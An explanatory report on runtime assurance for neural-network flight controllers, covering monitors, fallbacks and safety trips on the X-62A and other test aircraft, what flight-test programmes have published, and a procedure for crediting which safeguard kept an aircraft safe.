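# What aerospace flight-test records can show about runtime-assured learned autonomy

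## How a learned controller is flown under runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a way of flying an aircraft with a controller that nobody has proved safe. A trusted system monitors the untrusted controller throughout the flight and overrides it when the aircraft comes close to a safety limit. The untrusted controller can be a human pilot or conventional experimental software, but increasingly it is a learned controller, which is flight-control or tactical software, usually a neural network, trained on data or in simulation. In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, under tight restrictions. The aircraft is still used for this work. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that in April 2026 AI agents on board used live infrared data to steer it to intercept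 an airborne target.

Flights like these produce a record of hours flown, manoeuvres completed and occasions when the protection took over. Whether that record proves anything about safety depends on how the protection works and what each number measures.

### Why the usual software checks fail on a neural network

Engineers write ordinary flight software to meet written requirements. They trace every piece of code back to its requirement and run tests that exercise every branch. For the most critical software, they also test every outcome of every decision. An inspector can therefore find out why a particular line limits the nose-up command by tracing it to its requirement.

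A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and would look much the same whatever the network did. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as inferred from data, whereas conventional ones are hard-coded from requirements. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a test suite can run every line of the program while exercising very little of what the network might do in flight.

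The training method makes this worse for flight controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory, assumes reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in a simulator over thousands to millions of interactions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from the aircraft's state to a command. The designers chose the rewards but not the command the policy gives in a particular state, such as 400 knots with the nose 20 degrees down.

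Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a learned controller is safe. Commercial aviation aims to limit its gravest failures to a probability of about one in a billion flight hours, and the hazard analysis cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Certification rules are also incomplete. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the first standard for machine learning in aircraft covers only models that were trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and whose weights no longer change. That excludes reinforcement learning, for which EUROCAE's *WG-114* work plan lists a gap analysis targeted for June 2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still reports uncertainty about how to use and certify the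 technology with confidence.

### The parts of runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio to recover. An automatic system that the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), opens with this rescue. The untrusted controller was the pilot, but the same components are now used around neural networks.

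The primary controller issues commands to carry out the task. The monitor determines whether those commands, or the aircraft's present motion, threaten a limit. The fallback is a trusted controller or manoeuvre that takes over or corrects the command; in the Arizona case it was the roll and pull-up. A switching rule determines when control passes from the primary controller to the fallback, and sometimes when it passes back. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, adds input assurance, a function that makes sure the monitor and fallback receive valid data, because even a perfect monitor can still miss a danger if its altitude reading is wrong.

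Runtime assurance is attractive for learned controllers because the trusted parts treat the network as a black box that emits commands and need no account of how it works. Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial that verifying the protection therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the controller.

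The burden of proof therefore moves to the protection. Brat and Pai want it to be simpler than the function it supervises, as independent of that function as possible, and immune to the conditions that would make the function fail. They also want the fallback verified as safe from any viable state in which it might take over. This is demanding, because an untrusted controller can hand over an aircraft in very unusual attitudes. The tutorial warns that runtime assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller, and Brat and Pai still require that controller to be assured.

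### One control cycle, then one takeover

Hobbs and colleagues describe the sequence in unusual detail in their hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight test named "Have Leash". A neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-controlled lead aircraft. A safety pilot on board can disengage the learned controller at any time. The X-62A is one of two candidate aircraft.

Each cycle begins when the airframe sends the positions and motion of both aircraft to the network, the monitors, the safety pilot and a data recorder. The network uses this data to compute a desired command in pitch, roll, speed and yaw. A runtime-assurance module then checks whether the aircraft would keep a safe distance from the other aircraft and stay inside the permitted airspace under that command. If it would, the module passes the command on unchanged; otherwise it substitutes the closest command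 that meets both conditions. The result goes to a control selector, which also receives the safety pilot's stick inputs. A separate envelope monitor checks the aircraft's own state against a list of limits and determines which of the two commands the selector passes to the control surfaces.

Suppose the network commands a hard pull while the aircraft is far from the other aircraft and from any boundary. The first module, which guards separation and airspace, does not intervene. The angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, climbs past its limit. On the next cycle, the envelope monitor detects the violation and signals the selector, which drops the network's command and passes the safety pilot's instead. The aircraft returns to its normal flying qualities, the pilot recovers it, and that run of the experiment ends.

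The safety pilot can make the same change of control by sending the switch command, even when no limit has been reached. Although the two events may look alike in the aircraft's motion, their records are evidence about different safeguards.

### Switching to a fallback and correcting a command

Have Leash contains both of the main designs. Its envelope monitor switches, replacing the experimental command entirely with another. Some switching systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, while latched systems keep it until the aircraft meets a stated condition. The module that guards separation and airspace corrects the command instead. On every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem, choosing the command u that minimises ‖u_desired − u‖² subject to inequalities that keep the aircraft inside its safe region. The desired command therefore passes through unchanged when the aircraft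 is far from any limit, and is changed only as much as necessary when it is close to one. A related design blends the pilot's command with the fallback's in changing proportions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the X-62A with a human pilot as the untrusted controller.

Engineers like correcting the learned controller's commands because it disturbs the mission less than switching to a backup controller, but corrections are harder to count. A switch is recorded as one time-stamped event, while a filter that slightly trims a roll command for eleven seconds might be recorded as one intervention, several hundred, or none.

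### Acting while recovery is still possible

A monitor has to intervene while the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit. In the tutorial's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no braking can save it. The tutorial therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all states that break no rule now, from the safe set, the smaller collection of states from which the available controls can keep the system within the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to act before the system leaves the safe set.

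How much smaller depends on speed, the power of the fallback and how often the monitor samples. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues consider a drone that follows another and must keep a minimum distance from it. Their monitor samples at intervals, as real ones do, and they discovered only while doing their computer-checked proof that it required an upper bound on the interval.

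In an example with invented numbers, a follower must stay at least 30 metres behind a leader and is closing at 20 metres per second. The monitor checks the gap every half second, and the fallback can reduce the closing speed at 5 metres per second squared. The follower can close 10 metres between checks and another 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at any gap of 30 + 10 + 40 = 80 metres or less. If it checked every two seconds, the threshold would be 110 metres.

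Many of the takeovers in a flight record will therefore have occurred while the aircraft was well clear of trouble, and some will have interrupted a controller that was about to turn away by itself. The margin is also correct only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. If the real aircraft brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the 80-metre figure is wrong, and a proof based on it does not hold for that aircraft.

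### The X-62A and its safety trips

The X-62A, formerly the NF-16D and widely known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft and test new control systems. It was built to fly untrusted controllers long before it carried a neural network. *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) reports on its first test project, flown in September 1995. The aircraft already had over 100 automatic trips that shut off the experimental control system to guard against excessive loads, sensor or computer failures and structural vibration. When the experimental system tripped off during a landing approach, the safety pilot took control immediately.

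The Air Current reports that the safety-trip system now monitors over 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s. The 2022 upgrade, which gave the aircraft the computing power to run learned controllers, left the system unchanged. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip and then slowly improve. He said the team left the trips alone because they protect the aircraft very well.

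The limits cover quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, load factor (the g-force on the aircraft), airspeed, roll rate and control-surface deflection. Together they define an envelope smaller than the one an F-16 can fly, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. A safety trip on this aircraft therefore usually means that it neared the experiment's limits while still within the airframe's. The fallback is also unusual because it is automatic for the first moments and then the pilot takes over, so evidence that it works is partly evidence about well-trained test pilots.

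The arrangement is useful because the safety backup is separate from the experiment. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a fact sheet from the company that helped to run the aircraft, describes a quad-redundant automatic integrity monitor that backs up the safety pilot. Because the experimental system is not critical to safety of flight, its users can change it quickly without extensive verification. In Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, school staff say they can design a control law, try it in a simulator and fly it on the same day, whereas the normal process takes months. The separation also removed an obstacle to flying machine learning, which was long prohibited in aviation because of high risk and the lack of independent control, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

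### What a flight record counts

Flight hours include all time in the air, but the learned controller may be in command for only part of it. In a test like Have Leash, the safety pilot flies to the range and between experiments. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or scenario, and a flight usually contains several. Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points in five flights. In one ten-minute run of theirs, the pilot tried several times to break the limits, so a single test point can include more than one event of interest.

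A demand is an occasion when the monitor and fallback are needed to prevent a violation, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that they do not prevent it. A safety trip is an automatic disengagement of the experimental controller because a monitored limit was reached or approached. It is a false trip if the aircraft was in no danger. Trips and demands do not always coincide. In the 1995 project, the team dropped some planned configurations because they tripped off in flight, and such a trip ends the test point whether or not the aircraft needed rescuing. A monitor can also miss a real threat, in which case there is a demand but no trip. As part of the hazard analysis, designers are supposed to set acceptable rates of false trips and missed threats before flight.

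In an invented example, a programme reports 25 flight hours and 12 safety trips, all followed by a normal recovery. Reviewers later find that nine of the trips were false, and that the monitor once missed a threat and the safety pilot stepped in. The protection was therefore needed four times, for the three genuine trips and the missed threat, and failed once, although the programme's report could be read as 12 successes out of 12.

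### Four claims that a record may have to support

People cite flight records to support at least four claims: that these tests were safe, that the fallback works, that operational use will be safe, and that a more capable controller will be safe under the same protection.

To say that the tests were safe is to make a claim about the past and the combined effect of everything that protected the aircraft, including the safety pilot, the restricted envelope and the choice of manoeuvres. The flight log is strong evidence on this claim because it shows what happened and how near the aircraft came to harm, but it isn't conclusive, since a risky test can end well. Gray's statement that every X-62A flight test was "low risk", no riskier than normal F-16 flying, is a judgement about the whole arrangement, based as much on the design of the trips as on the results.

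Evidence about whether the fallback works comes from the occasions when it has to take over. A hundred flight hours in which the learned controller never threatened a limit provide almost no such evidence, so testers may learn much more from an afternoon of deliberately provoking takeovers. The evidence has to include the conditions at each takeover, because a fallback that recovers from a gentle climb may not recover from a steep inverted dive.

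Evidence for operational use must match the operational profile, meaning the range of conditions met in real use and how often each occurs. Have Leash shows how far test conditions can differ from that profile. Its plan allows flights only by day and in good visibility, with no adversary and no other traffic nearby apart from a photo aircraft, and every scenario must be planned beforehand and tried in simulation. Have Leash describes its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would require. In service, the aircraft may also fly without a safety pilot, who provided part of the fallback on which the test record depended.

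The claim that the protection will still work with a more capable controller has the best theoretical support and perhaps the least support from flight data. If the protection is correct for every possible command, it is correct for a better network's commands too, and the tutorial makes the same argument for a mechanism with verified outputs. Meeting that condition requires a monitor that covers every relevant hazard, an accurate model of the aircraft, and a fallback that works from every state in which the new controller could leave the aircraft. A controller that flies differently will also trip the protection at a different rate and in different places. If every recorded trip came from clumsy pulls near one limit, the record contains no test of a controller that flies just inside several limits at once.

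## What has been flown and what the programmes published

Programmes that fly learned controllers on jets usually announce how many flights they made, and sometimes how many test points. They rarely publish how often the protection system took over from the learned controller. Most of what is known about these takeovers comes from a sentence or two in an interview or news article.

Government statements are the best source for dates and numbers of flights, though public-affairs offices write them to announce milestones. Company releases add some figures missing from the official statements, but they tend to report successes without the number of attempts. Journalists who interview the crews sometimes get details that neither source includes. Research papers include flight paths and commands that an outsider can examine, but few of them cover fighters. The programmes usually call the software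 an "AI agent", which does not necessarily mean a learned controller, because engineers can also write an agent's rules by hand.

### The X-62A in December 2022

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 and chose dogfighting, air combat within visual range, as the test problem. In August 2020 the AI agent that won its simulator contest beat an experienced F-16 pilot, also in a simulator. The programme had planned to use small aircraft in the next stage, but according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the upgraded X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more.

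The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared the aircraft with the laboratory's programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's controllers flew against simulated opponents at close range, and AACO's flew against a simulated opponent beyond visual range. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the ACE software. A safety pilot was on board throughout.

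Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told DARPA's writers that each flight included "numerous" test points, with different starting conditions, simulated adversaries and simulated weapons, but he gave no number. He reported no major issues, though he mentioned some differences from the simulations without describing them. The flights used learned controllers. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, called them the first use of machine-learning agents to control a fighter's flight path.

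The official count of 12 is slightly uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* puts the first two flights on 9 December and reports that the team had planned to start on 1 December, which may be why the official dates begin then. It also reports that by 16 December ACE had flown about eight sorties and AACO about six, for a total of about 14. Because these figures are approximate and a flight that carried software from both programmes might have been counted twice, the official 12 is the safer number to use.

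A widely quoted figure of 17 hours comes from Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). The company, which built part of the upgrade, first writes that an AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, and later refers to a "17-plus hour flight". The figure is best read as a total for the campaign, although neither Lockheed Martin nor AFRL states this. It was almost certainly not a single flight. The school could fly the X-62A twice a day, and on 9 December the two programmes flew separately within hours of each other. A total of 17 hours would average about 85 minutes per flight over 12 flights, or about 73 minutes over 14, both plausible lengths for a fighter sortie.

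Even as a total, the figure is hard to use because Lockheed Martin does not say whether it covers all time in the air or only time under computer control. Either way, it combines time from at least five learned controllers: the four developers' ACE software and at least one AACO agent.

### Air Combat Evolution against a crewed F-16

ACE flew 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes three separate test windows, with engineers changing the software almost daily. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

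*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (Defense One, 2024) reports that officials would not give the results of the fights, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won missed the point, because the tests were meant to establish a safe way of trying out such agents in air combat. Valpiani defined trust as achieving the aims of a dogfight while complying with the safety and ethical norms taught to human pilots. He also said that some of the agents' behaviour had differed from what the team expected. A test team could count breaches of those norms, but the officials gave no such count.

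Their only statement about the safeguards came from Kohler, who said the test pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. That covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and only the pilot's switch, so it doesn't rule out a dogfight that ended in an automatic safety trip.

Some of the 21 flights are also among the 12 flown in December 2022, so adding the two figures would count them twice. If ACE flew about eight times that December, the two programmes together made an estimated 25 flights by September 2023, or about 27 if AACO flew six.

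DARPA records that the demonstrations continued in 2024 but gives no number of flights. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that one of them, in May 2024, carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles per hour while the aircraft pursued a crewed jet. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions another X-62A effort, in which a team took six months to train a liquid time-constant network and fly it live. This type of neural network changes its speed of response with its input. The list excludes the Guardrails flights of September 2024 because Singletary and colleagues made them with a human pilot.

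### The XQ-58A in July 2023

On 25 July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew learned controllers on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet built by Kratos, for three hours near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The laboratory had already tested the software in simulation and on the X-62A. This flight matters because nobody was on board to take the controls and because engineers have published a hazard analysis of the aircraft's protection. In its announcement, the laboratory gave the length of the flight and called it a success but did not report the number of interventions.

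### Have Remy

In the 2025 project Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-development arm, to find out whether controllers trained in simplified, randomised simulations would behave the same way in a real jet. The task was to evade a surface-to-air missile that existed only in software. Defense One (2026) describes one test in which, after a missile warning, the aircraft manoeuvred to evade without any action by the pilot.

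The magazine Aerospace America, which interviewed participants, has the fullest account. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and varied the conditions in the simulator, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had practised. The best agents moved up through low-, medium- and high-fidelity simulators. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents flew on the aircraft, over about six flights that autumn.

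A crew of two took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the missile, the missile hit it, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took back control and either landed or prepared another run.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight if there were six flights. If each test point was one run, the crews took over more than 100 times. Most of those takeovers were probably routine, because the task had finished. Takeovers that followed an exceeded limit would be evidence about the protection, but neither account reports how many there were.

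A third account, Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, seems to say there were none. It reports more than 100 test points in which the AI pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit, and stayed above a minimum speed, all "without requiring pilot intervention". An F-16 can pull about 9 g, so the limit was presumably set for the X-62A's experiments. The accounts can be reconciled in two ways. "Intervention" may mean only that no pilot had to cut a run short, while automatic trips ended some runs. Or the participant who listed the three possible endings may have been describing the test rules, and no run ended because a limit was exceeded. The people who flew the tests are the better source on the procedure itself.

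Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. First Lieutenant James Wang recalled one that turned left by banking right and pushing, which lifted the crew out of their seats and led into a dive. A fighter pilot would not normally fly that way. Wang did not say in this account whether the manoeuvre caused a safety trip.

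The stated result is that behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the aircraft. The participants stressed that they weren't measuring how many missiles the agents avoided, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin mentions monitoring software that assesses how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. This would directly measure the main claim, but the company published no values from it. Lockheed Martin also says engineers could debug and test updates within hours. The Aviationist (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the flights formed a repeating cycle of training and flying or a single sequence, so the test points may not all have used the same software.

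### HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS

The school ran two further X-62A projects side by side in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, the aircraft's Legion Pod infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet trainer and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The company describes a full cycle of simulation, training and flight, so it is reasonable to treat the agent as a learned controller.

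This test used a live sensor, whereas earlier AI testing had, by Lockheed Martin's account, relied on simulated target data. Information about a simulated target can be perfect, but a real sensor can lose its target or misjudge where it is, and here an error could have led the controller to manoeuvre badly around a crewed aircraft. The 27 intercepts are therefore good evidence that the chain from sensor to controls worked on those occasions. They don't give a success rate, because the company does not say how many intercepts the team attempted. It also does not report how close the two jets came or how many safety trips occurred. In the official account, Kohler confirms the task and the month but gives no figures.

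HAVE HOLIDAYS may have been more relevant to runtime assurance. Kohler lists three things tested on the X-62A's mission computer: an autonomous agent from an outside developer, "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from violating limits set by the user, and new chips for processing sensor data. Results from the safety-rule test would help in judging a runtime assurance system, but the school has not released a description of the rules, the number of times they acted or the number of flights. Kohler does not say whether the outside agent was learned, and it is unclear whether HAVE HOLIDAYS had its own flights or shared HAVE HEAT's.

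### The VENOM F-16s

VENOM, a joint Air Force and DARPA programme, fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets software fly them. Flights began at Eglin in June 2026 to check that the modified aircraft worked safely, and an AI agent first took control in July, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Neither AFRL nor DARPA (2026) gives the number of flights, the hours flown or the manoeuvres.

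Pilots stay in the cockpit and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit does not change the jet's core software. Before the first flight, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* reported that the hardware was also meant to prevent commands from overstressing the aircraft or exceeding what the pilot can tolerate. The 2026 announcements describe the switch but not any automatic limits, so they do not show how far the team achieved this aim.

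DARPA refers to "AI models" and an "AI agent" without saying how they were trained. The controller is probably learned, since VENOM grew out of ACE, but the announcements do not confirm this. DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, to test several agents in combat beyond visual range. If it does, VENOM could produce a much larger record than the X-62A, which is a single aircraft.

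### Saab's Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has put AI agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter. The first was Centaur, from the German defence company Helsing. Saab (2025) reports three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, in which Centaur flew the aircraft through manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and at times cut off the aircraft's data from command and control.

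Centaur is a learned controller. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, citing Helsing's website, reports that the company trains it by reinforcement learning. Nordic Defence Sector adds that a safety pilot was ready to take over. Saab's announcement doesn't give the number of takeovers or describe an automatic trip system like the X-62A's. Varying the conditions and removing data made the test harder, but without the number of runs or their outcomes, readers cannot tell how well Centaur performed.

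In November 2026 Saab announced its own AI agents. Singsit (2026) reported in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that one of them has controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. Working from Saab's press material, Kolibowski (2026) writes in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* that the agents trained over millions of simulated flight hours and use "various AI techniques". The flown agent is therefore very probably learned, at least in part. The simulated hours are evidence only about training, and Kolibowski does not give the number of real flights.

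Saab also stresses that the Gripen E can carry this software outside military test ranges, and Kolibowski mentions testing in civilian airspace. Such flights could be closer to ordinary operating conditions than flights over a closed range. Their value would depend on how much of each flight the agent controlled and what it was allowed to do, and Saab has specified neither.

### Uncrewed aircraft whose software may not be learned

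Several air forces are developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters. News reports often describe them as "autonomous", but the word does not establish whether a learned controller was flying. D'Urso (2026), in *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time*, reported that the two companies announced the first European flight of a Valkyrie with Airbus's mission system in October 2026. The partners want a combat-ready aircraft by 2029. The announcement concerns the combination of airframe and mission system, and the XQ-58A's earlier use does not make this flight evidence about machine learning.

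The same caution applies to reports from the United States. Mid Bay News describes a trial from Eglin of semi-autonomous aircraft intended to support piloted jets, but doesn't identify the kind of software they used. Airforce Technology, which carried Singsit's article, also reported that an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's prototype combat drones, in an autonomy test. The drone could have followed the F-22 pilot's orders using a conventional autopilot.

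By contrast, Helsing's uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, clearly uses learning but has not yet flown. ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports that Centaur beat human pilots several times in simulated combat in the CA-1. The first test flight is due in 2027. The simulated wins may be evidence about Centaur's tactics, but they add nothing to the flight record.

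### A small interceptor with more open results

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the most informative account of how a learned controller behaved in flight. The controller steers a small fixed-wing drone into a target while keeping the target in the drone's field of view. Early flights went badly, and the team could not tell whether the controller had learned behaviour that worked only in the simulator or the drone's perception system had failed to follow the target.

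The researchers separated the two possibilities by replacing the real target with a virtual one. They flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. The controller could intercept the target and flew much as it had in simulation, which suggested that perception had caused the earlier trouble.

The paper also reports a flaw that a press release would probably have left out. Each training engagement ended at interception, so training never covered what to do afterwards. A real aircraft flies on through a virtual target, and in three of the six stationary engagements the controller then turned aggressively to get the target back in view. The paper plots the flight paths and control-surface commands, so readers can see this behaviour instead of relying on a summary. Fourteen engagements by a small drone are a small sample and reveal little about how a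 fighter would fly. But if the X-62A programmes published the same kind of data, outsiders could check for similar unexpected behaviour.

### Published and unpublished quantities

The table covers the full-size aircraft that have flown with software known or likely to be learned. It also includes HAVE HOLIDAYS, whose agent may not have been learned. "Not published" means that the programme's announcements and the press accounts described above give no figure, not that the figure is zero.

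| Programme and date | Flights | Hours | Test points | Safety trips | False trips | Pilot takeovers | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | 12 | More than 17, probably a total | "Numerous" per flight; total not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Official: AFRL. Hours from a company: Lockheed Martin |
| ACE on the X-62A, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21, overlapping with the row above | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | No use of the safety switch in the dogfights; otherwise not published | Official: Kohler |
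| ACE on the X-62A, 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Official: DARPA |
| XQ-58A, July 2023 | 1 | 3 | Not published | Not published | Not published | No pilot on board; remote takeovers not published | Official: Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Gripen E with Centaur, May to June 2025 | 3 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Company: Saab |
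| Have Remy on the X-62A, autumn 2025 | About 6 | Not published | More than 100 | Not published | Not published | After each run; number due to exceeded limits not published | Interviews: Aerospace America. Test points from a company: Lockheed Martin |
| HAVE HEAT on the X-62A, April 2026 | 8 | Not published | 27 intercepts; attempts not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Company: Lockheed Martin |
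| HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A, April 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Official: Kohler |
| VENOM F-16, from July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Official: DARPA and AFRL |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agent, announced November 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Company material: Kolibowski |

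No row gives the number of safety trips or false trips, and without the number of safety trips, nobody outside the programmes can work out how many were false. This gap matters even where the other figures are good. Suppose two projects each flew 100 test points, with two ending in safety trips in the first project and 40 in the second. The first controller mostly stayed within its limits, while the second depended heavily on the protection. If both projects published only their flights and test points, their rows would be identical.

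The programmes almost certainly have these numbers, since an automatic disengagement is easy to log. Security may be part of the reason they have not published them, as it was for the dogfight results, though it is harder to see what an adversary would gain from a count of false trips alone.

None of the announcements for the flights in the table mentions an accident. This is weak evidence that there were none, because press releases about milestones are unlikely to disclose accidents, and air forces usually report them separately. A reviewer who wants to use accident-free flying as evidence would need the accident and incident reports for each aircraft and a statement of whether the learned controller was engaged during each event.

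## Which safeguard kept the aircraft safe

When an aircraft lands undamaged after a learned controller has flown it, any of five things may have kept it safe. The controller may have flown well. A command limiter may have cut a dangerous command back to a fixed maximum. An automatic trip may have disengaged the controller, or the safety pilot may have done so first. The test rules may also have kept the aircraft far enough from danger that even a bad mistake did no harm.

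The people who run the X-62A credit its protections more than the software for keeping it safe. Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes Colonel Valpiani as saying that the aircraft can test "very low-maturity" software that may perform poorly, while its boundaries keep the aircraft and crew from ever really being at risk. In an interview with The Air Current, Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" and rated every flight test as low risk. If both men are right, the flights would have been safe even with a poor controller, so safe landings on this aircraft are weak evidence that a controller flies well.

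Test rules are easy to overlook because flight logs don't record them. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe NASA flights of an F/A-18 whose experimental controllers adjusted themselves in flight but did not use neural networks. The team tuned the controllers for 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no unexpected combination of control-surface positions could overload the structure and the pilot had room to recover from a loss of control. A serious error there might have done no damage even if every other safeguard had failed.

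### A procedure for classifying events

Reviewers can decide which safeguard to credit by examining the events one at a time. An event here is any occasion when a safeguard acted or the aircraft came within a chosen margin of a limit.

1. Check that the learned controller was in command. Set aside planned handovers, such as the pilot taking over at the end of a run.
2. Recover the command that the controller issued before any limiter or filter changed it.
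3. Use the time stamps to find the first safeguard that changed what the aircraft did.
4. Replay the event in a simulator with the safeguards switched off. If the aircraft would have broken a limit, credit the safeguard that acted first. If it would have stayed within its limits, credit the controller, and record any automatic trip as false.
5. If no safeguard acted, ask whether the same behaviour would have been safe without the test rules, for instance with a real opponent instead of a simulated one. If not, credit the rule.

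The fourth step is the weak one because it depends on the simulator and on the controller behaving the same way each time. Valpiani told Prince that a machine-learning algorithm given the same task twice may produce completely different outcomes. Reviewers should replay each event many times with slightly different starting conditions and mark the event "undetermined" if the results conflict.

In the invented log below, an agent flies seven test points against a simulated opponent, with a real photo aircraft nearby. The experiment requires the agent's aircraft to stay at or below 6 g, at least 1,000 feet from any real aircraft, and within limits on sideslip and angle of attack. The command limiter caps g. The automatic trips cover the aircraft's own motion but not its distance from others.

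| Test point | What happened | What the replay showed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent turned at 5.4 g. No safeguard acted. | Safe with all safeguards off | Controller |
| 2 | The agent asked for 7.5 g. The limiter allowed 6 g. | The aircraft would have exceeded 6 g | Command limiter |
| 3 | The agent rolled left and right in growing swings until an automatic trip disengaged it. | Sideslip would have passed its limit a second later | Automatic trip |
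| 4 | An automatic trip disengaged the agent at a high angle of attack. | The agent was already lowering the nose and would have stayed within the limit | Controller (false trip) |
| 5 | The safety pilot disengaged the agent as it closed on the photo aircraft. | The agent would have passed at 600 feet, and no automatic trip would have acted | Safety pilot |
| 6 | The agent flew straight through the simulated opponent. No safeguard acted. | A real opponent would have meant a collision | Test rule |
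| 7 | The agent finished its task and the pilot took over as planned. | Safe with all safeguards off | Controller |

The controller stayed safe without intervention on only three of the seven test points. The automatic trips were needed twice, on test points 3 and 5, and worked once. An announcement could still truthfully report seven test points with no limit broken and two safety trips, both successful.

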